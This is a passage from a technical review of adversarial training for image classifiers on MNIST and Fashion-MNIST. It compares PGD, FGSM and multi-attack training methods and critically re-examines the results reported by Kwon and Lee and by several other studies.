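A developer can run any of these attacks inside the training loop. Training against one attack, usually PGD, is the baseline for diversity-based methods, and it is hard to beat on MNIST.

### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

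Here θ is the network's weights, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training applied to the loss after the attack. The order matters because, as the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out, the attacker moves second and can fit the change to the weights the defender has chosen.

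For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the inner maximum has an exact answer. The worst change lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ1 length of the weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues could write the loss after the attack directly:

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b))\big).$$

In the running example, a budget of 0.1 turns the margin of 2 into −1.92 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.06.

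The formula also implies that, if both classes are equally common and every image counts equally, gradient descent on this loss shrinks a pixel's weight unless the pixel's average brightness differs between the classes by more than 2ε. If the difference is smaller, the attacker can erase it by brightening the pixel by ε in one class and darkening it by ε in the other. At a budget of 0.1, a pixel that averages 0.5 in one class and 0.4 in the other is therefore useless against the attack, even though it helps on unaltered images. In this way, adversarial training removes the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

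A deep network has no such formula, so training alternates between the two problems. An attack finds an approximate maximum, and the developer updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at the attacked image. The justification is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the maximising point. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a typical network's loss is not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. According to the tutorial, the procedure works better the closer the attack comes to the true maximum.

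### One training step

In pseudocode, PGD training on one batch of images $x$ with correct labels $y$ looks like this:

```
δ ← random value between −ε and ε for every pixel
repeat K times:                      (inner loop: weights fixed)
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    clip δ to between −ε and ε, and x + δ to between 0 and 1
h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
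θ ← θ − η · h                        (outer loop: images fixed)
```

The step size α scales the updates to the pixels, and the learning rate η scales the updates to the weights. The image keeps its correct label, so the network learns to label the altered 3 as "3". When $K = 1$, α = ε and the perturbation starts at zero, this procedure is FGSM training.

With $K$ attack steps, each image requires $K+1$ gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. For $K=40$, an epoch (one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images) takes about 2.5 million gradient computations.

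### Stored and recomputed examples

It takes less computation to attack a trained network once, store the altered images and add them to the training set. This removes the inner maximum from the problem, because the stored changes do not depend on the weights being trained.

For the linear classifier, the stored changes initially shift the score by 3.92. Suppose retraining keeps the weights the same size but flips their signs on half of the pixels. The stored changes then cancel out and leave the score unchanged, so the training loss looks good, even though a fresh attack on the new weights still shifts the score by 3.92. If the developer recomputes the examples for every batch, the loss immediately reflects this weakness, and training has to reduce it.

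Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed their adversarial examples during training so that the examples would "resist the current version of the model". Szegedy's team had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but their attack was too slow to make this practical. FGSM made recomputation practical because it needs only one extra gradient. A full Carlini-Wagner search is still too slow to repeat for every batch, so a developer who wants such examples has to store them or use a much shorter search.

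Even when the adversarial examples are recomputed during training, training can lower the loss by making the network's gradients misleading, so that the attack finds only weak examples. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this happens with single-step attacks. Examples computed on other, fixed models avoid the problem because the network being trained cannot influence how strong they are.

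### From FGSM to PGD on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with FGSM at a budget of 0.25, giving the losses on clean and attacked images equal weight. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. FGSM images computed on the original network produced a 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly above the 17.9% from images computed on the trained network itself. A white-box attack should cause more errors than a transferred one, so this result may be a mild case of gradient masking.

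The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to the attack used in training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed on ImageNet that such resistance may not extend to other attacks. They trained a network with a single-step attack aimed at the least likely label. At a budget of 16/255, or about 0.06, the network labelled 73.9% of images correctly under that attack but only 1.5% under its iterative version, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

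Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3. Their network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. This network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and at least 95.4% under transfer attacks. It kept 94.0% under PGD with a Carlini-Wagner loss, which was not used in training. Mądry and colleagues also published the model and challenged others to break it.

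Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) obtained a similar result with a smaller network while testing faster training methods in *Fast is better than free*. PGD training at a budget of 0.3 gave 99.2% clean accuracy and 89.9% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. At a budget of 0.1, the network was small enough for an exact check of its robustness. Its accuracy was 97.7% under PGD and 96.7% by the exact check, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for about one image in a hundred. At 0.3 the check was too slow to run.

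These scores are partly due to MNIST itself. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their network had learned to threshold the pixels, much like explicit rounding. Accuracy dropped sharply at budgets just above 0.3, perhaps because the thresholds were fitted to that value. The network was also much weaker against ℓ2 changes. Tramèr and colleagues add that rounding alone gives similar robustness without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, where no such shortcut exists, PGD training at a budget of 8/255 gave only 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

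### Network capacity

A robust network must give one label to the whole box of allowed images around each digit. The boundary between classes must bend around these boxes, so it can need a more complicated shape than a boundary that only separates the digits themselves.

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on MNIST, starting with 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units and repeatedly doubling these numbers. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell. On CIFAR-10, making the network's layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

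A comparison between single-attack and diverse training therefore needs to use the same network for both. The network should also be large enough for the harder task, or a diverse method may fail for lack of capacity even if its examples are good.

### Choosing the settings

The training budget should be at least as large as the test budget. Mądry and colleagues' networks did at least as well at budgets below the training value. But Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet that training at a fixed ε made networks robust only to that ε, and they recommend drawing a random budget for each image. The difference may come from the attack used in training. Single-step examples that start from the original image change nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so training includes few changes of intermediate size.

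The steps together have to be long enough to cross the box, because a random start can lie at one edge and the most damaging point at the other, 2ε away. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at different budgets, they used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which cover 2.5ε in total. Their MNIST training attack uses 40 steps of 0.01, which cover 0.4 in total. That is enough to reach an edge from the centre but not to cross the box, which is 0.6 wide.

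Random starts matter in training because, without them, a network can learn a loss that is flat exactly at the training images and steep just beside them. Restarts matter less in training, and Mądry and colleagues used none, since each image gets a new random start in every epoch anyway. In testing, restarts are worth the extra computation because the tester wants the worst case for each image.

Methods differ most in how much they train on clean images. Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial images alone, while Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean images half of the loss. Kurakin and colleagues made half of each batch adversarial but gave those images a weight of 0.3, so they contributed about 23% of the total weight. According to the tutorial, including some clean loss tends to improve clean accuracy slightly.

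### Results on Fashion-MNIST

Researchers usually attack Fashion-MNIST with smaller perturbation budgets than they use on MNIST. *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack* (2020), for instance, uses budgets up to 0.3 on MNIST but only 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, because the Fashion-MNIST classes are harder to separate and smaller changes are enough to cause misclassification.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on the clothing images with 20-step PGD, weighting clean and adversarial loss equally. Without adversarial training, the network classified 91.6% of unaltered images correctly, but none under 20 steps of PGD from three random starts at a budget of 0.1. Training at 0.1 raised accuracy under this attack to 73.0%, but accuracy was only 8.4% when the attack budget was 0.2. Training at 0.2 gave 75.3% accuracy against attacks at 0.1 and 68.2% at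 0.2, so the larger training budget was better in both tests.

Durgule's figures probably understate what PGD training can achieve on Fashion-MNIST. The network was small, and Durgule used clean accuracy to decide when to stop training, although clean accuracy can keep improving after robustness has stopped improving. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial validation error was a more useful guide on MNIST.

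*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) presents a method that trains on a guaranteed upper limit on the loss instead of on attacked images. At a budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, its network had 78.3% accuracy on clean images and 68.4% under PGD. It was provably correct on at least 65.5% of test images under any attack within the budget. Durgule's network had higher clean and PGD accuracy but has no such guarantee.

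The table compares networks trained against a single attack, each tested at the budget used in its training. The networks and test attacks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Study | Images and ε | Training attack | Clean share of loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST, 0.25 | FGSM | Half | 99.2% | 82.1%, FGSM only |
| *From adversarial examples to training robust models* | MNIST, 0.1 | PGD, 20 steps of 0.01 | None | 99.15% | 97.1%, PGD, 40 steps |
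| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | None | 98.8% | 89.3%, PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts |
| Wong and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | FGSM from a random start, step 0.375 | None | 99.2% | 88.8%, PGD, 50 steps, 10 starts |
| Durgule | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | PGD, 20 steps of 0.025 | Half | 86.0% | 73.0%, PGD, 20 steps, 3 starts |
| Durgule | Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | PGD, 20 steps of 0.05 | Half | 84.4% | 68.2%, PGD, 20 steps, 3 starts |

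### Practice in 2025 and 2026

PGD training is still the usual reference point. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) calls PGD the default choice for adversarial training, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes adversarial training as the most reliable known defence. Most current work uses colour photographs, with budgets near 8/255 and fewer steps than the MNIST recipe. *SORA* (2026), for example, trains from random starts with either 2 steps of 4/255 or 10 steps of 2/255.

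The rest of the training procedure has also changed. Pan follows a common benchmark protocol that measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch and keeps the weights with the best score. It also maintains a running average of the weights, which tends to be more stable than the weights themselves.

Much recent research tries to make single-step training safe, because it needs far less computation than multi-step training. Wong and colleagues started this line of work by showing that FGSM from a random start nearly matched PGD on MNIST, with 88.8% against 89.9%. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of complementary attacks, Pan's single-step method reaches 27.15% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It slightly outperforms the multi-step reference with about half the computation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, multi-step PGD needs so little computation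 that there is little reason to accept the extra risk of single-step training.

### Signs that training has failed

Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly collapses while the network still appears robust to the training attack. When Wong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM started from the original image, their network reached 85.2% accuracy on clean images but 0% under PGD. A random start raised the PGD accuracy to 44.0%, but doubling the step size to 2ε brought it back to 0%.

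Pan retrained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%. A developer who watched only clean accuracy or a weak attack would have thought training was going well. The only early warning was that the FGSM and PGD directions drifted apart over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, a period too short for checks after each epoch to catch.

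Wong and colleagues address this by testing a small batch with PGD during training and stopping when accuracy collapses. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average. This prevented lasting collapse in every run of one method, which failed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights.

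Researchers disagree about whether variety among the examples prevents the collapse. Wong and colleagues argue that the examples need to cover the whole box, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the restricted directions of a single step. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) concludes that diversity is not crucial. A random start also shortens the average change, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate. An improvement from more varied examples may therefore have a simpler cause, such as a difference in the average size of the changes. At a budget of 16/255, random starts were no longer enough, and the network reached 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

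Another warning sign is higher accuracy under attack than on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change to the image, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or one that did not use the correct label. They also found it in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network, on 79 of 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. Ordinary adversarial errors outnumbered these cases and hid the effect, so lower accuracy under attack does not rule out label leaking.

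Training can also get stuck from the start. If a ten-class network gives every class the same probability, its accuracy stays near 10% and its loss near 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved that a large enough budget always makes a linear classifier give the same output for every input, and they saw the same failure in some deep networks. The 2ε rule gives the intuition for the linear case, because at a budget of 0.5 no pixel's average can differ between classes by more than 2ε, and every weight shrinks. On MNIST, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training stops working above a budget of about 0.35, but can succeed if it starts from a network trained at a smaller budget. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend raising the budget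 gradually.

PGD training also has a slower failure, called robust overfitting. After a certain point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that stopping earlier lowered one CIFAR-10 network's error under ℓ2 attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the best newer methods of the time. If a diversity-based method beats a PGD baseline that was trained for too long, the difference may therefore come from when training stopped.

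## Training on four attack methods at once

PGD training prepares a network for one attack method, but an attacker can use another. In *Diversity Adversarial Training against Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Kwon and Lee (2021) therefore trained a network on examples from FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner together. They reported a large drop in attack success on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The variety of attacks may not have caused the drop, because their network may also have been trained on four times as many adversarial examples as the single-attack network they compared it with.

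### Three networks and 4,000 examples

The defender has two networks: a local model, used only to compute adversarial examples, and the target model that needs protection. The attacker has a third, the holdout model. The procedure is:

1. Train all three networks separately on the ordinary training images.
2. Compute 1,000 adversarial examples on the local model with each of the four methods.
3. Pair these 4,000 examples with their correct labels, add them to the training set and train the target model further.
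4. Compute adversarial examples on the holdout model and try them on the target model.

All three are small convolutional networks with similar accuracy before any adversarial training.

| Model | Convolutional layers | Hidden fully connected layers | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Four, 3×3, with 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters | 200 and 200 units | 99.43% | 92.13% |
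| Target | Three, 5×5, with 64 filters each | 128 units | 99.26% | 92.04% |
| Holdout | Four, 3×3, with 128, 64, 64 and 64 filters | 128 units | 99.32% | 92.21% |

The paper's appendix gives a different target model for MNIST, with the same layers as the local model but 50 epochs of training instead of 20. If the appendix is right, the training examples came from a network with the target's architecture and were probably better suited to it than the main text implies.

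Kwon and Lee computed their examples once instead of for every batch, so the examples could not reveal any new weakness that the target developed during training. Added to 60,000 ordinary images, they also made up only about 6% of the training set, or eight images in a batch of 128. Kwon and Lee chose 1,000 per method because many studies evaluate attacks on 1,000 examples, but training may require more than measuring a success rate does.

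### Did attack success fall by 27% or to 27%?

Kwon and Lee count an attack as successful when the target model gives the label that the attacker chose. On MNIST, more than 89.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model, and less than 32.9% succeeded against the model trained on all four methods. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 85.9% and 35.2%. Accuracy on unmodified images fell by about half a percentage point on both datasets, from 99.26% to 98.7% on MNIST and from 92.04% to 91.5% on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, this drop raised the number of errors on the 10,000 test images from 74 to about 130.

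The abstract reports a much smaller improvement, with attack success lowered "by an average of 27.2 and 24.3%" on the two datasets. A drop from over 89.9% to under 32.9% is at least 57 percentage points, and the drop on Fashion-MNIST is at least 50.7. The abstract's figures don't fit as relative reductions either, since cutting 89.9% by 27.2% of its value would leave 65.4%.

The figures agree if attack success fell *to* an average of 27.2% on MNIST and 24.3% on Fashion-MNIST, since both averages are below the stated upper limits of 32.9% and 35.2%. Kwon and Lee also report average improvements of 44.8% and 40.1% over a network trained on a single attack method. If those are percentage points, attacks on the single-method network succeeded 72.0% of the time on MNIST and 64.4% on Fashion-MNIST, which is between the defended and undefended rates.

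The 27.2 could also be the drop in percentage points from the single-method network, and the 44.8% the same drop in relative terms. The rates for the single-method and four-method networks would then be 60.7% and 33.5% on MNIST, and 60.6% and 36.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Both four-method averages would exceed the stated upper limits, though only by about a point. A fall "to" 27.2% and 24.3% is therefore the most likely meaning, but this is an inference, because the paper's bar charts plot a rate for each attack method and its text gives only the limits, not the defended network's average.

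### How unknown were the attacks?

Kwon and Lee conclude that their method resists unknown adversarial attacks. Their test used a holdout model that was new to the target, but the attack methods were presumably the same four used in training, since they name no others. If so, a network trained only on FGSM would face three unfamiliar methods, while a network trained on all four would face none. The better score of the network trained on all four shows that it helps to train on the methods the attacker will use, but not that the network would resist other methods.

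Kwon and Lee describe the single-method network too briefly to establish what the comparison measured. They say it was trained with one approach "such as FGSM", but they don't give the number of examples, and the reference they cite for it is the MNIST database itself. If they gave it 1,000 examples, it differed from the four-method network in quantity as well as variety. Training on fixed FGSM examples is also a weak baseline. By comparison, transfer attacks at a budget of 0.3 on Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network produced at most 4.6% errors of any kind.

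That comparison is only rough, because Kwon and Lee state no perturbation budgets. They give no ε for FGSM or I-FGSM and no κ for Carlini-Wagner, although either setting can move a success rate across most of the range from 0% to 100%. Their FGSM formula also adds the sign of the gradient for the *target* class, which would push an image away from the label the attacker wants. This may be a misprint, but it is unclear which attack they ran.

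Kwon and Lee report targeted success rates, but DeepFool cannot aim at a chosen label, and they do not explain how they scored it. A targeted success rate of 32.9% also means only that robust accuracy was at most 67.1%, because images given any other wrong label count as failures of the attack. The "failure rate" charted in the appendix is 100% minus the success rate, so it includes those images too.

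Kwon and Lee did not run a white-box test. They assume that the attacker has no information about the target model, which is reasonable for a system that keeps its weights secret. But an attacker without the weights can still mount a stronger attack than the one they tested. They trained the holdout model only on ordinary images, and an attacker who had read the paper could also train one on adversarial examples from the same four methods. Attacks generated from an adversarially trained model lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network far more than attacks generated from an ordinary one. The assumption also doesn't rule out gradient-free attacks.

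Kwon and Lee acknowledge that they tested two greyscale datasets, that other attack methods exist, and that they used only one local model. They suggest trying several local models and generating examples with a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce new images. These changes would add variety, but they would not show how much variety contributed to the existing result.

### What a second or third method adds

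*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training in Defending against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Park and So, 2020) describes a similar MNIST experiment from a few months earlier in more detail. The experiment used FGSM with ε at 0.2, the ℓ2 version of Carlini-Wagner with κ at 5, and the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels, here up to 20% of them. Park and So altered all 60,000 training images with each method and trained on every combination. They then computed attacks on the test images using a separate network of the same design.

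The table gives accuracy under attack for LeNet5, a small convolutional network. Each figure is the median between epochs 20 and 50.

| Adversarial examples in training | FGSM | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 61.1% | 46.1% |
| FGSM | 99.3% | 60.3% | 65.1% |
| JSMA | 48.5% | 96.4% | 75.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.2% | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| FGSM and JSMA | 99.3% | 95.2% | 84.9% |
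| FGSM and Carlini-Wagner | 99.3% | 63.0% | 99.4% |
| JSMA and Carlini-Wagner | 70.7% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| All three | 99.2% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The network learned to handle every method it trained on. Training on all three lowered accuracy against each one by at most 1.4 points compared with training on that method alone, and clean accuracy stayed at 99.3%. A developer who knows which methods the attacker will use therefore has good reason to include them all in training.

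Accuracy varied much more under attack methods left out of training. Training on JSMA and Carlini-Wagner together raised accuracy under FGSM to 70.7%, compared with 61.2% for the better of the two alone. Training on FGSM and JSMA gave a similar improvement under Carlini-Wagner. But training on FGSM and Carlini-Wagner left accuracy under JSMA at 63.0%, barely above the undefended network's 61.1%, even though training used 120,000 adversarial examples. Park and So attribute this to JSMA images having a different distribution from the others, which fits with JSMA concentrating its changes on a few pixels.

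On ResNet18, a network with about 17 times as many parameters, the advantage of adding a second method almost disappeared. Against FGSM, training on the other two methods gave 86.6%, compared with 85.7% for training on Carlini-Wagner alone. Against Carlini-Wagner, training on two methods gave 97.5%, compared with 96.7% for one. Against JSMA, the network trained on the other two methods scored 75.1%, slightly below the undefended network's 76.8%.

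Park and So's undefended LeNet5 mislabelled 39% to 58% of the attacked images, even though the source model had the same design and any wrong label counted as an error. Kwon and Lee report over 89.9% success with a different design and a chosen label, which should be harder. They probably used larger changes or a higher κ, or counted success more loosely than their definition implies.

An attack method used in training can still be harder to resist when the adversarial examples come from a different source model. Park and So trained some networks with data augmentation (randomly rotating, shifting and partly erasing the training images) and others without it. Training on all three methods gave about 99% accuracy under FGSM when the defender and attacker both used augmentation or both did not, but 85% to 87% when only one did. Undefended networks already scored 70% to 71% in the mismatched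 cases, so adversarial training added only about 15 points. Kwon and Lee's source models differed in design, so a similar mismatch may explain part of the attack success that remained in their test.

### Separating variety from quantity

Park and So also used more training examples whenever they used more attack methods, so their ten-point gains on LeNet5 could come from the extra examples or the extra methods. The table adapts Kwon and Lee's procedure to vary the two independently, so that their effects can be separated.

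| Images added to the training set | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One method | 1,000 | The starting point for comparison |
| One method, repeated for each of the four | 4,000 | More examples without more variety |
| Four methods, 250 examples each | 1,000 | More variety without more examples |
| Four methods, 1,000 examples each | 4,000 | Both, as in Kwon and Lee's procedure |
| Unaltered images | 4,000 | The effect of further training alone |

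Suppose attacks succeed 72% of the time after training on 1,000 examples from one method, 40% on average after 4,000 from one method, and 27% after 4,000 from all four. The larger number of examples would explain 32 points of the 45-point improvement, and the variety of methods would explain 13. The set with 250 examples per method would show whether variety also helps when examples are scarce. The mixed set should beat the best single method as well as the average one, because otherwise a developer could use the best method alone.

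FGSM gives one altered version of each image, so 4,000 different FGSM examples require 4,000 originals. A mixed set made by altering 1,000 originals in four ways would also have 4,000 examples, but fewer handwriting samples than the FGSM set. The simplest solution is to use the same 4,000 originals in every large set and, for the mixed set, assign each one to a method at random. Every network should also start from the same weights and receive the same number of weight updates.

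Mixing attack methods also mixes perturbation sizes, since FGSM changes an image more than DeepFool does. Earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shows that perturbation size can matter even when the number of examples is fixed. They trained MNIST networks for five more epochs on a copy of the training set perturbed with either DeepFool or FGSM. The DeepFool examples raised robustness, measured by the average size of the change needed to fool the network, by about 50%, while the FGSM examples could lower it. On clean digits, the convolutional network's error was 0.8% after training on DeepFool examples and 4.4% after training on FGSM examples, compared with 1% after further training on clean images.

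Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM changes were so large that some altered digits really did belong to another class. When they doubled or tripled the DeepFool changes, the network became less robust, which supports that explanation. They measured robustness with DeepFool, which may favour a network trained on DeepFool examples, but this can't explain the higher error on ordinary digits. One or two methods in Kwon and Lee's mixture may therefore have provided most of the benefit while another did harm. A fair test would include a single-method set with a range of perturbation sizes, to check whether mixing sizes is enough without mixing methods.

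The evaluation should state every attack budget, count any wrong label as an error and report union accuracy. It should test the networks against the four attack methods used in training and at least one other, such as JSMA, with examples generated on both an ordinary holdout model and one trained like the target. Adding a white-box attack and a network trained with recomputed PGD examples would show how the approach compares with the usual baseline. Each network should be trained and tested several times from different starting weights. With 1,000 attacked images, sampling alone makes a measured success rate of 30% uncertain by about 3 points, and differences between training runs add to that.

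None of this takes long on MNIST. Using a single consumer graphics card, Park and So computed 60,000 FGSM examples on LeNet5 in 48 seconds and 60,000 Carlini-Wagner examples in about two and a quarter hours. At that rate, 4,000 Carlini-Wagner examples would take around nine minutes.

Varied adversarial training seems to have similar limits on deepfake images. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested adversarial training on networks that recognise faked images, adding both attack methods and source models. The more varied training usually lowered attack success, but the gains were "not uniform" and did not fully make up for differences between the training and test data. In one setting, training with an attack designed specifically for deepfakes gave the lowest attack success rate, so the choice of attack can matter as much as the number of attacks.

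### Recomputed examples and a white-box attacker

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, strengthened both the training and the attacks. One of their training sets combined clean MNIST digits with PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples. This was close to Kwon and Lee's mixture, but they recomputed the examples as the network changed. The attacker had full access to the weights and could try several attacks on each image, including AutoAttack and stronger settings than any used in training.

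Under this test, the best existing defence in their comparison kept 3.4% union accuracy on MNIST, while their method reached 25.9%. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and no convolutions, so a better design might score higher. Even so, the result shows that a high score against transferred examples may be a poor predictor of accuracy against a white-box attacker who can choose among methods.

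Their method changes how the network weighs the different attacks. Simply averaging the loss over all of them lets a network make up for a bad result on one with good results on the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore add a penalty for uneven losses:

$$L = \text{average loss over the attacks} + \beta \cdot \text{variance of those losses}.$$

Losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 have the same average as three losses of 0.6, but their variance is 0.32 instead of zero. With β at 1, adding the variance to the average gives totals of 0.92 and 0.6, so training favours the even losses. Ibrahim and colleagues treat clean images as one of the attacks in this calculation, and switch the penalty on only after accuracy on the training attacks has levelled off. The method often lowered accuracy in the easiest cases, usually clean images, but raised it by more in the hardest. This suggests that adding several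 attacks to the training set is not enough, because part of the difficulty lies in how training combines them.

### Raising the strength in stages

In *Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?*, Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues (2025) present the Various Attacks framework, which also varies the attack during training but controls which images receive which attack and when. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, not on MNIST, using a large network (WideResNet-34) and attacks with a budget of 8/255.

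Before training starts, they measure how much each attack raises the loss on each class of image. They use these measurements to set up the schedule:

1. Divide training into phases and give each phase a group of attacks of similar strength, with the weakest group first.
2. Within a phase, rotate the attacks through the classes, so that every class meets every attack in the group for at least one epoch.
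3. At the end of the phase, take the class with the highest average loss and assign it the attack that raises its loss most. Remove that attack from the pool and repeat with the next class.

The rotation keeps the examples varied, which matters because a class trained on only some of the attacks tends to be less robust to the others. The last step concentrates on the classes easiest to attack, since these lower overall accuracy. The published pseudocode matches attacks to classes more loosely than this description. It picks one attack per batch based on the batch's average predicted class, so in a batch of mixed classes many images would get an attack meant for another class.

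The framework computes adversarial examples on the current network and applies only one attack to each image per epoch, so adding attack methods does not add training examples. It therefore avoids the two main weaknesses of Kwon and Lee's procedure. On CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than standard PGD training both on clean images and under attack.

| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
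|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard PGD | 86.89% | 57.78% | 51.56% | 48.32% |
| CIFAR-10, Various Attacks | 91.15% | 64.98% | 68.58% | 55.74% |
| CIFAR-100, standard PGD | 60.73% | 31.08% | 27.64% | 24.90% |
| CIFAR-100, Various Attacks | 61.90% | 32.77% | 30.11% | 25.93% |

The 17-point advantage under PGD on CIFAR-10 is probably overstated. The network scored higher under 40 steps of PGD than under FGSM, although repeated steps should do more damage, as they did to the standard network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, was almost 13 points lower than under PGD, compared with a 3-point drop for the standard network. These results are a warning sign of gradient masking. The AutoAttack scores are the safer comparison and show an advantage of 7.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100.

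Khamaiseh and colleagues credit the variety of attacks for these gains, and point to an earlier method that raised the strength of a single attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, that method reached 78.6% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.1% under AutoAttack. Standard PGD training also uses a single attack but reached 48.3% under AutoAttack, so a lack of variety cannot by itself explain the earlier method's failure. The framework also differs from standard training in its schedule and in how it assigns attacks to classes, and either could contribute to the improvement.

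Khamaiseh and colleagues tested variety most directly by training pairs of networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in whether one attack was included. Adding Carlini-Wagner improved both clean and robust accuracy, as did adding the momentum iterative method, a version of I-FGSM that carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. Adding FGSM significantly lowered both, and they concluded that it was unsuitable for training. In Kwon and Lee's mixture, however, FGSM supplied a quarter of the adversarial examples. An easy first test of whether all four methods belong in that mixture would be to replace the FGSM examples with 1,000 more from one of the other methods.

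## Training on perturbation types that conflict

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD all search the same ℓ∞ box. A new perturbation type gives the attacker a different set of images to search, and robustness over one set implies little about robustness over another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on a simple artificial task no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. On MNIST, their networks trained on three types at once scored 13 to 25 points lower against each type than a network trained on that type alone.

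The table shows what an attacker can do to an MNIST digit with the budgets they used.

| Budget | Concentrated on a few pixels | Spread over all 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | No pixel can change by more than 0.3 | 0.3 each |
| ℓ1, 10 | Turns 10 black pixels white | 0.013 each |
| ℓ2, 2 | Turns 4 black pixels white | 0.071 each |

None of these sets contains another. Changing every pixel by 0.3 far exceeds the ℓ1 budget, while turning one pixel from black to white exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. This may be why training on FGSM and Carlini-Wagner examples protected so little against JSMA in Park and So's experiment, since JSMA concentrates its changes on a few pixels.

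### A task on which no classifier resists both types

Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task comes from earlier work on the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

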